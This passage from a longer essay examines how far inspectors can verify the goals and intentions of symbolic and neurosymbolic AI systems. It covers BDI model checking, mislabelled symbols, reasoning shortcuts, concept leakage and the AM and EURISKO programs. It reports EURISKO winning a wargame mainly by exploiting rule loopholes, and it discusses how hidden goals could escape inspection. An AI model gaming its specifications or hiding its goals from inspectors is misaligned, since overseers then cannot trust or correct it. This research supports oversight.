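This division of labour suits people's strengths. In the survey that included the symposium, deciding whether a given run fitted a formula was the easiest task for every group. The specialists got 8 percent of those questions wrong, compared with 34 percent when they wrote formulas. ARTEMIS users have an even easier task, since they compare a run with what they want and never see the formula.

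The questions can only separate candidates that the language model has proposed. If every candidate for the delivery robot is about its battery, none of the questions will be about parcels. A program that searches through the robot's possible runs has a similar limitation. It will find Monday's loop within four cycles if an engineer asks whether a waiting parcel could stay in the mailroom forever. But if the engineer asks only whether the robot could run out of power that morning, the program will correctly return "no" without revealing the loop.

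## Can a program with declared goals be proved to intend no harm?

A program that searches through the delivery robot's runs could also check whether the robot ever intends something harmful, but only if the robot's software stores intentions in a form the program can find. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages were designed to store intentions this way, and they are the strongest case for explicit representation.

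### Intention as commitment

The BDI model comes from Michael Bratman's philosophy of action. In his 1987 book, Bratman treats an intention as a commitment rather than a strong desire. A woman may want both to see a film tonight and to stay at home. Once she intends to see the film, she stops weighing the two, works out how to get to the cinema, and turns down conflicting invitations. The commitment is not absolute. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) quotes Bratman and two colleagues, who wrote in a 1988 paper that an agent must sometimes give up a plan when it comes to believe the plan no longer works.

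A BDI program stores its beliefs, which may be wrong, separately from its goals. It also has a library of plans. Each plan has a goal, a condition for using the plan, and a list of steps. A step can be an action or a further goal with plans of its own. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes the agent's intentions as the partly executed plans it has committed to.

Winikoff and Cranefield give an example in which the goal is to get home.

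| Plan | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A train is due soon | Walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, walk home |
| B | It isn't raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C | None | Walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one, walk home |

Suppose it is raining and a train is due. The agent updates its beliefs, takes up the goal of getting home, and finds that plans A and C apply. It picks A, which becomes its intention, and walks to the station. The train is late, so the second step fails and the agent drops the plan. It checks the conditions again, rules out B because of the rain, and commits to C. If a bus strike makes C fail but the rain has stopped, it can still try B. If B fails too, the agent has no plans left and the goal fails.

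At any moment an inspector can look up what the agent is trying to achieve, which plan it has chosen, and which belief made that plan applicable.

### Every state of a program

Model checking examines every state a program can reach. A state includes everything the program holds at one moment, such as its beliefs, goals and half-finished plans. The checker tests a stated property against all possible runs, and if a run breaks the property, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

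Dennis gives a small example of an agent with two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The agent can hold either belief, both or neither, so there are four cases to check. To prove that the agent always tries to stop for an obstacle, an engineer should look most closely at the case where it holds both beliefs, because both rules then apply.

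Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, propose using this method to prove that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes will turn out badly. In symbols, the property is

□(B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ)

Here φ is any goal, B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", □ means "at every moment", ◊ means "at some later moment", and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever the agent believes that achieving φ would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

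The formula is stricter than a ban on intending harm. Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, but he knew the fire would burn it, so an agent that obeyed the formula could not have intended to start the fire.

Fisher and colleagues point out that no one can prove that a person intends no harm. Safety assessments for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. If a BDI program makes the pilot's decisions, an inspector can check that assumption.

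*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact definitions of "believes" and "intends" that the checker needs. An agent believes a fact if the fact follows from its stored beliefs by the program's own rules. It intends φ if φ is one of its stored goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve φ. The checker's language allows only simple facts as beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken", so an engineer can't enter the formula above unchanged. One workaround is to give the agent a belief such as "this route is dangerous" and prove that it never adopts a route it believes is dangerous.

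### Satellites that report what they believe

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on software for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch lines if one broke. The team had already tested the software on physical models in a laboratory and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused faults.

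The checker ran the agent's actual code. Each time the agent acted, the team supplied every combination of a chosen set of inputs in place of the satellite's hardware. These are four of the results, from a dual-core laptop. The first, third and fourth assume that the satellite's route planner works, and the first and third also assume that its manoeuvres succeed.

| What the checker proved | States | Time |
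|---|---|---|
| If no thruster breaks, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| A satellite tells its leader it is in position only if it believes it is | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If one thruster can break but is always repairable, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If any thruster can break, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

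The second of these properties shows that this program never reports being in position when it believes otherwise. That is close to the kind of assurance an inspector would want, though none of these is the no-harm property itself.

With the checker, the team also found errors that testing had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan for when it abandoned a manoeuvre and then learned that a thruster was broken, or for when a repaired thruster broke again. The team added plans for these cases.

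The table also shows how quickly the work grows. The third proof covers faults in only one thruster, because the conditions for all three made the problem too large to construct in reasonable time. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, and the checker may have to consider every combination each time the agent acts.

Fisher and colleagues applied the same method to an unmanned aircraft and three of the UK's Rules of the Air. They proved, for instance, that whenever the aircraft's agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi.

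### What a proof about beliefs leaves out

The agent may believe it has clearance when it does not. Fisher and colleagues accept this, because nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what an action will do. They compare the agent to a person who makes the safest choice possible with the information available. They call such an agent "innocent" if it causes harm because its information was wrong.

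Engineers have to add assumptions to prove anything about the world itself. Dennis and colleagues proved that a search robot on a three-by-three grid will visit every square if it never believes it has seen a survivor. It follows that the robot will find a survivor who stays still, provided its sensors and motors work correctly. If the survivor moves, the proof fails because the robot and survivor may never be in the same square at the same time. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) likewise notes that checks on an agent's program assume correct sensors, which is a bigger assumption when a trained network interprets the camera images.

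A missing belief is as much of a problem as a false one. An agent that never considers whether its actions are harmful has no beliefs about harm, so it satisfies the formula however much damage it does. The proof is useful only if the agent also works out the likely consequences of its choices.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that simulates each available action and scores the result for everyone involved. In the original design, a safe outcome scored 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10, so the robot would bump into a person to keep them out of the hole. In physical trials, with small robots playing the people, it always saved a lone person. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

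For the proof, Dennis and colleagues modelled the laboratory floor as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a clear path to them, that person never falls in. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

This was true for both people, which is surprising because the robot might have had to choose between them. But whenever both were in danger, the hole happened to block the way to the second person. That depended on the robot always moving first to the same far corner. The result would have been different if it had chosen at random among equally good squares. The proof is correct for that grid and that way of breaking ties, but it doesn't guarantee in general that the robot saves everyone it can reach.

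The no-harm formula also gives no guidance when every option is harmful. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a BDI agent for unmanned aircraft. ETHAN chooses among plans from a separate planning program, which labels each plan with the ethical principles it would break, for example by causing a collision. The researchers used model checking to show that ETHAN breaks a principle only when all its other options are worse.

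Someone has to decide which violations of an agent's principles are worse than others. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes an aircraft agent that has a ranked list of principles and prefers plans that break the fewest and least serious ones. The researchers checked that their implementation followed the preferences they had chosen, but not that those preferences matched the values of the people affected.

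The definition of "intends" is a more serious limit for someone looking for hidden goals, because it covers only goals in the agent's store. Suppose engineers rewrote the delivery robot as a BDI agent with the goal "parcel delivered" and a plan that begins with charging the battery and checking the sensors. While the robot was stuck at its charger on Monday morning, it would still have that goal and a selected plan for it. The checker would report, correctly by its definition, that the robot intended to deliver the parcel. It would find no intention to keep the battery full, because nobody had declared that as a goal.

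Engineers can get around this by trying to prove claims about a program's results as well as its intentions. Fisher and colleagues tried and failed to prove that a satellite would always return to its path. One reason was that if the satellite received a request to go elsewhere while returning, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once, although none of its declared goals was to do so. The checker found the fault because the team had asked where the satellite would end up.

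### Twenty-five trillion paths

Testers would have had trouble finding such faults by running the program repeatedly. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths that a BDI agent can take through its plans, including every order in which it might try them and every point where an action might fail.

Suppose a goal has two plans, and each plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. The agent may try either plan first, and it tries the other if the first fails. The goal can then succeed in 2*s* + 2*fs* ways, where the second term counts the runs in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. It can fail in 2*f*² ways. If each plan is a single action, *s* and *f* are both 1, so the goal can succeed in four ways and fail in two.

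Now suppose each plan consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, another subgoal and a final action. If each subgoal can succeed in *S* ways and fail in *F* ways, the plan can succeed in *S*² ways and fail in 1 + (*F* + *S*)(1 + *S*) ways. Using the simplest case, where *S* is 4 and *F* is 2, the plan can succeed in 16 ways and fail in 31. Putting these into the first pair of formulas gives 1,024 ways to achieve the larger goal and 1,922 ways to fail. Adding one more level of goals produces trillions of ways.

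| Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Paths that succeed | Paths that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | about 6.3 trillion | about 18.2 trillion |

Testing every path through the program with 62 actions would take almost 780 years at a thousand tests a second. A real business program at Daimler, with 57 goals, had more than 1.5 trillion paths, even assuming that each of its plans contained only one action.

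Most of the paths come from the agent's ability to try another plan when one fails. Without it, the 62-action program would have only 128 successful paths and 614 failed ones. But this ability also makes BDI agents reliable. In a somewhat larger example, where each action has a 5 percent chance of failing, the main goal fails 72 percent of the time without backup plans and less than 1 percent of the time with them.

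Testing every path is a very demanding standard. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated that 141 tests would be enough to run every branch of the 62-action program at least once. That is feasible, but covering every branch is generally considered the minimum. An agent's earlier actions can change how it behaves later, so a branch that works in one test may fail after a different series of events.

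A model checker doesn't have to follow every path separately, because many paths lead to the same state. Ten plans can fail in 3,628,800 different orders, but if the agent records only which plans have failed, those orders all end in the same state and pass through only 1,024 possible sets of failed plans. Winikoff and Cranefield add that a checker can verify a subgoal for all circumstances and then combine the result with proofs about other subgoals.

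This makes proof more promising than exhaustive testing, but still not easy. If each failure leaves a different trace in the agent's beliefs, fewer paths lead to the same state. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checkers for agent programs could still handle only quite small systems.

### Plans that nobody wrote in advance

The satellite proofs also relied on people writing all the plans beforehand. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) considers agents that replace failing actions, possibly with ones they have learned. It assumes engineers must verify the agent again whenever such a change affects its plans.

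Programmers could save some work by generating the plans automatically. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) proposes a method in which people write goals as logical formulas and a program produces plans for every combination of the facts the agent may be unsure about. People still have to state the goals correctly, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no fact.

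Some engineers still choose BDI agents because these agents are verifiable. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends one for a robot's main decisions, since a checker can examine the code before the robot runs it, without slowing the robot down. It also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language for people who might misread temporal logic.

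Language models complicate such proofs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reviews ways of combining them with BDI agents. In one system, NatBDI, developers still write the plan library, but in a restricted form of ordinary language. The review also describes how language models can divide large tasks into subgoals and adapt plans as circumstances change. If a model does this while the agent is running, the agent may follow plans that the checker never examined.

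One alternative is to check each new plan before the agent carries it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in limited settings, such as household robotics or customer service, but not the plans of 50 to more than 500 actions that agents need for software engineering or web browsing. Checking agents one at a time is also insufficient when several work together, because they can pass on tasks and influence one another. Dennis and colleagues combined proofs about separate satellites, but assumed that messages arrived intact and that no agent was malicious.

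Another possibility, based on ETHAN's design, is to have a language model propose plans and a small BDI agent choose among them. Engineers could then prove that the agent always picks the least harmful plan according to each plan's labels, without verifying the language model. But if the language model supplied the labels and left "collision" off a plan that would cause one, the agent could choose that plan without violating anything the engineers had proved.

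## Do the symbols mean what their labels say?

Any program with explicit symbols can have a problem like a missing "collision" label, because the program runs on the symbols and only the reader relies on what their names mean.

### A loop called UNDERSTAND

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers that the names in their own programs could mislead them. A programmer who names a main loop UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL, has assumed what they need to show. He recommends calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding (passage reprinted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

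The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of his examples, a program that represents happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. Neither node contains anything. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program works as before, but the claim that happiness is a G1073 no longer looks like knowledge.

The same test works on the delivery robot. Rule 6, which sends the robot to fetch a waiting parcel if it is carrying nothing, might become "If G1 and not G2, do G3." The robot would behave as before, since G1 would still turn true whenever the scale under the mailroom shelf registered a weight. An inspector would have to look at the scale to find out what G1 meant. The original name, "parcel waiting", makes that check seem unnecessary, so the inspector might never learn that the coffee mug can also make the symbol true.

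GOAL is the name on McDermott's list most likely to mislead someone inspecting a program's intentions. A search for the program's goals will find whatever the programmers labeled GOAL, whether or not it functions as one.

### Sprinklers and neurons

The alignment researcher John Wentworth took this further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks very easy to understand. His argument that it isn't has four steps:

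1. The model's behaviour does not depend on its labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
2. To interpret a model is to connect its internal parts to things in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that reliably responds to trees have interpreted it, because they know what it corresponds to.
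3. To interpret a symbolic model in this sense, someone would have to ignore the labels and work out what each node corresponds to.
4. People are no better at doing this for a node labelled "tree" than for a neuron.

Wentworth concludes that symbolic models are no easier to interpret than neural networks. He adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are becoming dominant, because nobody assumes they already know what an unlabelled neuron means.

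Programs run the same way whatever people call their symbols, but Wentworth's definition of interpretation is too narrow for an inspector. It covers grounding and leaves out tracing and prediction, which don't always need labels. The delivery robot's charging loop would be just as visible in a table of G-numbers. One commenter on the post argued that it would be huge progress to discover that a neural network was running a known reasoning procedure on a large web of probabilities, even if researchers could not tell what the items in the web stood for. Someone who builds the web directly knows from the start which procedure runs on it.

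Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title was too strong. If a symbolic model needs 5 unlabelled parts to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, he argued, the symbolic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, basically neither is interpretable, and he expects this of any system that learns a model of the whole world. He suggested the milder title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

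Other commenters questioned whether a labelled node is as hard to check as a neuron. One argued that in a handmade model, a person chooses what each part means and then designs the structure to fit. Neurons designed that way would be interpretable too, so in this view the trouble comes from learning rather than from neurons. Another thought that human mistakes in labelling were easier to correct than those of "a completely opaque labelling process". The confusion over "gene" in Wikidata supports this, because once researchers had noticed it, they could list the links to remove.

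The reply was that a fair comparison needs two systems that can do the same job, and nobody can hand-write a logical model that does everything a neural network can.

### Red lights and pedestrians

Neurosymbolic systems test this dispute because people write the rules and name the symbols, but a network learns when each symbol is true. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews one way this connection can fail, the reasoning shortcut, in which a network learns the wrong meanings but still gives the right answers.

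In their main example, a self-driving car's network takes a camera image and outputs two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian". A written rule makes the car stop if either is true and go otherwise. The training data record only whether the car should have stopped, because paying people to mark every pedestrian in every image is expensive. Since either symbol makes the car stop, the network can learn to output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and training won't correct it.

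The street may contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. For each of these four situations, the network could output any of the four combinations of symbols, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to map situations to outputs. The table shows how many outputs lead to the right decision in each situation. The ambulance column is for a vehicle that may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

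| What is on the street | Car | Ambulance | Outputs that suit the car | Outputs that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | 3 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | 3 | 2 |
| Both | Stop | Stop | 3 | 2 |
| Mappings that are always right | | | 27 | 4 |

For the car alone, the network must output "neither" when the street is clear, but in the other three situations any output with at least one symbol leads to the right decision. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that always produce the right decision. The symbols always mean what their names suggest in only one of them, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More driving data would not rule out the shortcuts, because they produce the right decision in every possible situation.

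*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the general formula. Each decision that follows from *n* situations contributes a factor of *n*ⁿ, and the total is the product of these factors. Here the total is 1¹ × 3³. The right answers can determine the right meanings only if each decision follows from exactly one situation, which is seldom true.

Suppose engineers move the trained network from the car to the ambulance. With 15 of the 27 mappings, the ambulance would drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation, because the network would output only "red light". With another eight, it would stop unnecessarily at red lights. The remaining four work for both vehicles.

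If the engineers instead train the network on both vehicles' decisions from the start, only those four mappings remain, and the "pedestrian" symbol is correct in all of them. When a pedestrian is in the road, the network may still be wrong about whether there is also a red light, because neither vehicle's decision depends on the light in that case.

A shortcut also undermines two benefits of explicit rules, explanations and proofs. A car that stopped for a pedestrian may give a red light as the reason. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic calculation but does not cover how the network produced the symbols. An engineer might also prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would guarantee little if the network never outputs that symbol.

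Goals can go wrong in the same way. The review by Marconato and colleagues describes a simulated agent whose written task is to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, while avoiding lava. Because the agent may collect the two objects in either order, it can learn their names the wrong way round and still complete the task perfectly. An inspector who read "gem" in its log would then expect it to walk to the gem, but it would go to the pickaxe. Researchers counted the shortcuts that temporal-logic tasks of this kind allow and found extremely high numbers.

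If the rule is loose enough, the network can satisfy it without learning to tell the symbols apart. Marra and colleagues describe a network that has to read three handwritten digits, given only the rule that the first two must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by calling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### How often it happens

A network that could learn a shortcut might still learn the right meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens, using three well-known neurosymbolic systems and two small tasks. One task was to tell whether the number of 1s among three binary digits was odd or even, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every possible combination. For each system and task, the researchers trained models until they had 30 that gave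 nearly perfect answers, then checked what the symbols meant.

On the odd-or-even task, all the models had learned shortcuts. On the addition task, the share of models that had learned them was 96.7, 82.9 or 100 percent, depending on the system. These rates fell to zero when the researchers made each network process the digits separately. A network that sees both digits at once can swap them, for example, without changing the sum.

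Separate processing was not enough when the training data had gaps. In another experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both misses and false alarms, were between 85 and 99 for the sums but no more than 0.3 for recognising the digits. An inspector who saw only the sums would not have noticed that the models were misidentifying the digits.

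Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, what the training rewards, and the design of the network. The driving rule allows shortcuts because three situations lead to the same decision, and the even-and-odd experiment shows that gaps in the data can allow them too. The usual training makes shortcuts more likely by rewarding only the final answer, and a flexible network can learn almost any wrong mapping.

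An example in the 2026 review shows how much the choice of data matters. Suppose a network has seen only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It would get both right even if it misread 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity. The network can get 5 + 5 = 10 right only if it reads 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

The most realistic test used a collection of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. The researchers trained one of the systems in several ways.

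| What the training rewarded | F1 score for actions | F1 score for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Right actions and a wide spread of symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Right actions and right symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All three | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The system trained only on actions was one of the best drivers in the table but had the lowest symbol score. Shortcuts can't explain all of that low score, since even the systems trained on the right symbols scored only about 60. But the 21-point gap suggests that the system could have learned much better meanings, and that training on actions did not reward it for doing so.

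This evidence comes from research benchmarks, and the 2026 review says it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications. It also rightly notes that shortcuts do no harm to someone who needs only accurate answers to the original task. They matter to people who want to reuse the symbols or understand the system, including inspectors.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols in the training data. In the driving example, if people label images with only a red light, the number of mappings that produce the right driving decisions falls from 27 to 9. Labelling images with only a pedestrian as well cuts it to 3, and labelling all three kinds of stop leaves only the correct mapping. But the number of combinations to label doubles with each added yes-or-no symbol. The 21 symbols in the real driving data have more than two million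 combinations, although the rules exclude some of them.

Labels also have to be accurate. On the real driving data, the labels did not correct the symbols for turning left, because people had marked the relevant symbols as absent in many images where the car should have turned. Engineers could get cheaper labels from a large pretrained model, but the 2026 review cites studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

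Labels alone did little in the even-and-odd experiment: they raised one system's digit score to 21.5 and left the other two below 1. When Marconato and colleagues also encouraged the networks to use the full range of digits, the three scores rose to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

Training on more tasks can work very well. In one experiment, models that learned only to add a few pairs of digits scored zero at recognising the digits. Models that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored at least 98. But someone has to find suitable tasks and collect the right answers for each.

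It is also easy to misjudge which tasks are enough to rule out wrong readings. For the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right, although the 2026 review claims that knowing the sum and the product rules out every wrong reading.

Another option is to require that a second network can redraw the image from the symbols, which forces different situations to have different outputs. For the car, this leaves 1 × 3! = 6 mappings instead of 27, but one of them still swaps red lights and pedestrians. Redrawing a real street scene is also very hard.

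*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) tries to show people which symbols to distrust instead of correcting the symbols. Standard systems are highly confident even about symbols they have learned wrongly. BEARS trains several networks that must all give the right answers but are encouraged to disagree about the symbols. For instance, one might label every pedestrian as a red light, and another might label every red light as a pedestrian. Averaging their predictions gives each of these symbols a probability of about 50 percent. If the networks also detect green lights, they agree about those, because confusing them with anything else would lead to wrong answers, and the average stays confident.

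A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many neurosymbolic systems treat the symbols as independent given the image. If such a network gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 50 percent each, it would imply a 25 percent chance that neither was there, and the car might go. An average of several networks can give each symbol 50 percent and still give zero probability to both being absent.

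BEARS needs no symbol labels. An ensemble of 5 to 10 networks was enough in practice, though training several networks takes more compute than training one. BEARS can also reduce the amount of labelling needed by showing people which symbols are most uncertain, but the wrong meanings remain until someone labels the symbols. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that they are right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

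Wentworth's argument holds up fairly well here. To check whether the symbol "pedestrian" means pedestrian, someone has to compare the network's output with images whose contents they know, and they would test a neuron the same way. Byrnes's reply holds up too, because the driving system has 21 named symbols to check, far fewer than the weights in its network.

Because explicit rules are written down, a program can also estimate, before anyone trains a network, how many shortcuts they allow. The 2026 review describes a tool that does this and a method that checks whether the rules and data leave any shortcut at all. Engineers can use these to find out whether a symbol could acquire the wrong meaning, but not whether it has.

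### Symbols that carry extra information

Even an accurate symbol can mislead an inspector. In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores an image for a list of concepts that people have named, and a second model uses only those scores to give an answer. People usually label the concepts in the training data, and users can read and correct the scores. But a score can also carry information that its name does not cover, a problem called leakage.

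*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a model must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". Both concepts are false for the other eight digits, half of which are odd. If all ten digits are equally common, even a model given the true value of both concepts could be right at most 60 percent of the time.

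Leakage lets a model exceed that limit, because the first stage outputs scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. A 7 might score 0.02 for "is a 3" and an 8 might score 0.06. A reader would take both scores to mean "not a 3", but the second stage can learn to tell them apart. Training the two stages together encourages the first to pass on anything useful, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage occurs even when the first stage has finished training before anyone chooses the task.

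*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. It also describes how leakage can make the model's answers worse when a user corrects a concept by hand. Changing the 8's score from 0.06 to 0, for example, makes the score more accurate but removes information the second stage was relying on.

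Leakage matters to an inspector looking for a hidden goal, because a decision could depend on something that has no name anywhere in the system. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance, so ordinary testing may not reveal it. The paper tests for leakage by predicting the answer from the model's scores for the concepts least related to it. If this works better than predicting from the true values of those concepts, the scores are leaking.

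One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the second stage, as in the "hard" models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). This removes the fine differences between scores, but can also remove information the model needs. Some designers deliberately let extra information bypass the named concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such models to the named concepts can substantially degrade their performance.

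Some newer designs seem to do better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer describe the images. A model that relied only on the meaning of its concepts would then have to guess, and with ten classes it would be right 10 percent of the time. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labelling, leaked strongly.

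## What happens when a symbolic system learns its own rules?

In the driving systems, a network learned when each symbol was true, but people wrote the rules that used the symbols. A few symbolic programs write the rules themselves. Their output is still a list of separate statements that anyone can read. But nobody had those rules in mind before the program produced them, so an inspector has no human author to ask what a rule is for.

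### How AM arrived at numbers

Before he started Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician, for his doctorate at Stanford. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. By modifying and combining its concepts, AM reached arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good began to fall, from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent, and it started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

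*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines the step that took AM from sets to numbers. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists were equal, and AM had loosened it into a test for whether they were the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two that passed the looser test would also pass the stricter one. Its solution was to replace every item with the letter T, so "cat, dog, hat" and "red, blue, green" both became "T, T, T".

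AM now had a concept of bags of Ts, which Lenat named "Numbers". Haase argues that Lenat supplied the connection between these bags and the idea of number by choosing that name. The heuristic could do nothing more with the bags it had made, so AM used it only once.

Outsiders had trouble working out how AM did such things. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, found that Lenat's written descriptions did not match the program. Lenat accepted most of their detailed points. He had printed about 240 rules, but the code contained about 150, because he had often coded several as one large block. Some of the printed rules lacked their first condition, which he had left out to avoid repeating a heading. He maintained that he had described the control mechanism correctly and that only the rules needed more detail, but the rules were the part that people were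 supposed to be able to read.

MYCIN's English rules came straight from its code, so they could not diverge from it in this way. People reading about AM had to trust its author's paraphrase. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the papers on AM and its successor avoided implementation details, and that Lenat said in recent decades that he had kept no copy of either program. The code later turned up in public archives.

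### EURISKO

Lenat thought AM had stalled because its heuristics suited sets better than numbers. AM's successor, EURISKO, could write new heuristics. It stored each concept as a record with named slots (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). The Worth slot held a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful the concept had been, and another slot recorded who or what had created it. Heuristics were concepts too, so one heuristic could examine, score or rewrite another.

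At first, each heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, some filled with more than a page of code, and almost any change EURISKO made left the heuristic useless. Over several years, Lenat divided the code among dozens of slots, each for one kind of test or action, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three. EURISKO's changes then produced sensible rules much more often. Small pieces with a known purpose helped the program for much the same reason they help a human editor.

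In one case, EURISKO tried to generalise a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for whether it might be relevant. The new version passed this test far more often but was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO gave each new rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how well it worked, and eventually made two of them permanent.

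EURISKO became famous for winning a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The game's designers had concluded from a computer analysis that about 20 enormous ships would be best. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. EURISKO won in 1981, and again in 1982 with a different fleet after the organisers changed the rules.

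Lenat admits that EURISKO mostly found loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. The game's designers had written all these rules themselves, in English, but did not foresee the loopholes a thorough search would find.

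The rules EURISKO learned could be readable but misleading. After energy guns did badly in simulated battles, it produced the rule that a weapon which can't hit anything at one range probably isn't worth having in large numbers. The rule fits energy guns, which can't hit at long range, but they did badly mainly because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Lenat still considered it a good heuristic, though someone reading it would get the wrong explanation for the guns' poor record.

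Lenat also helped decide which of EURISKO's rules survived. Each morning, he went through the night's output, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win. EURISKO's rules may therefore have been easier to understand than those it would have kept on its own.

### The rule that took credit

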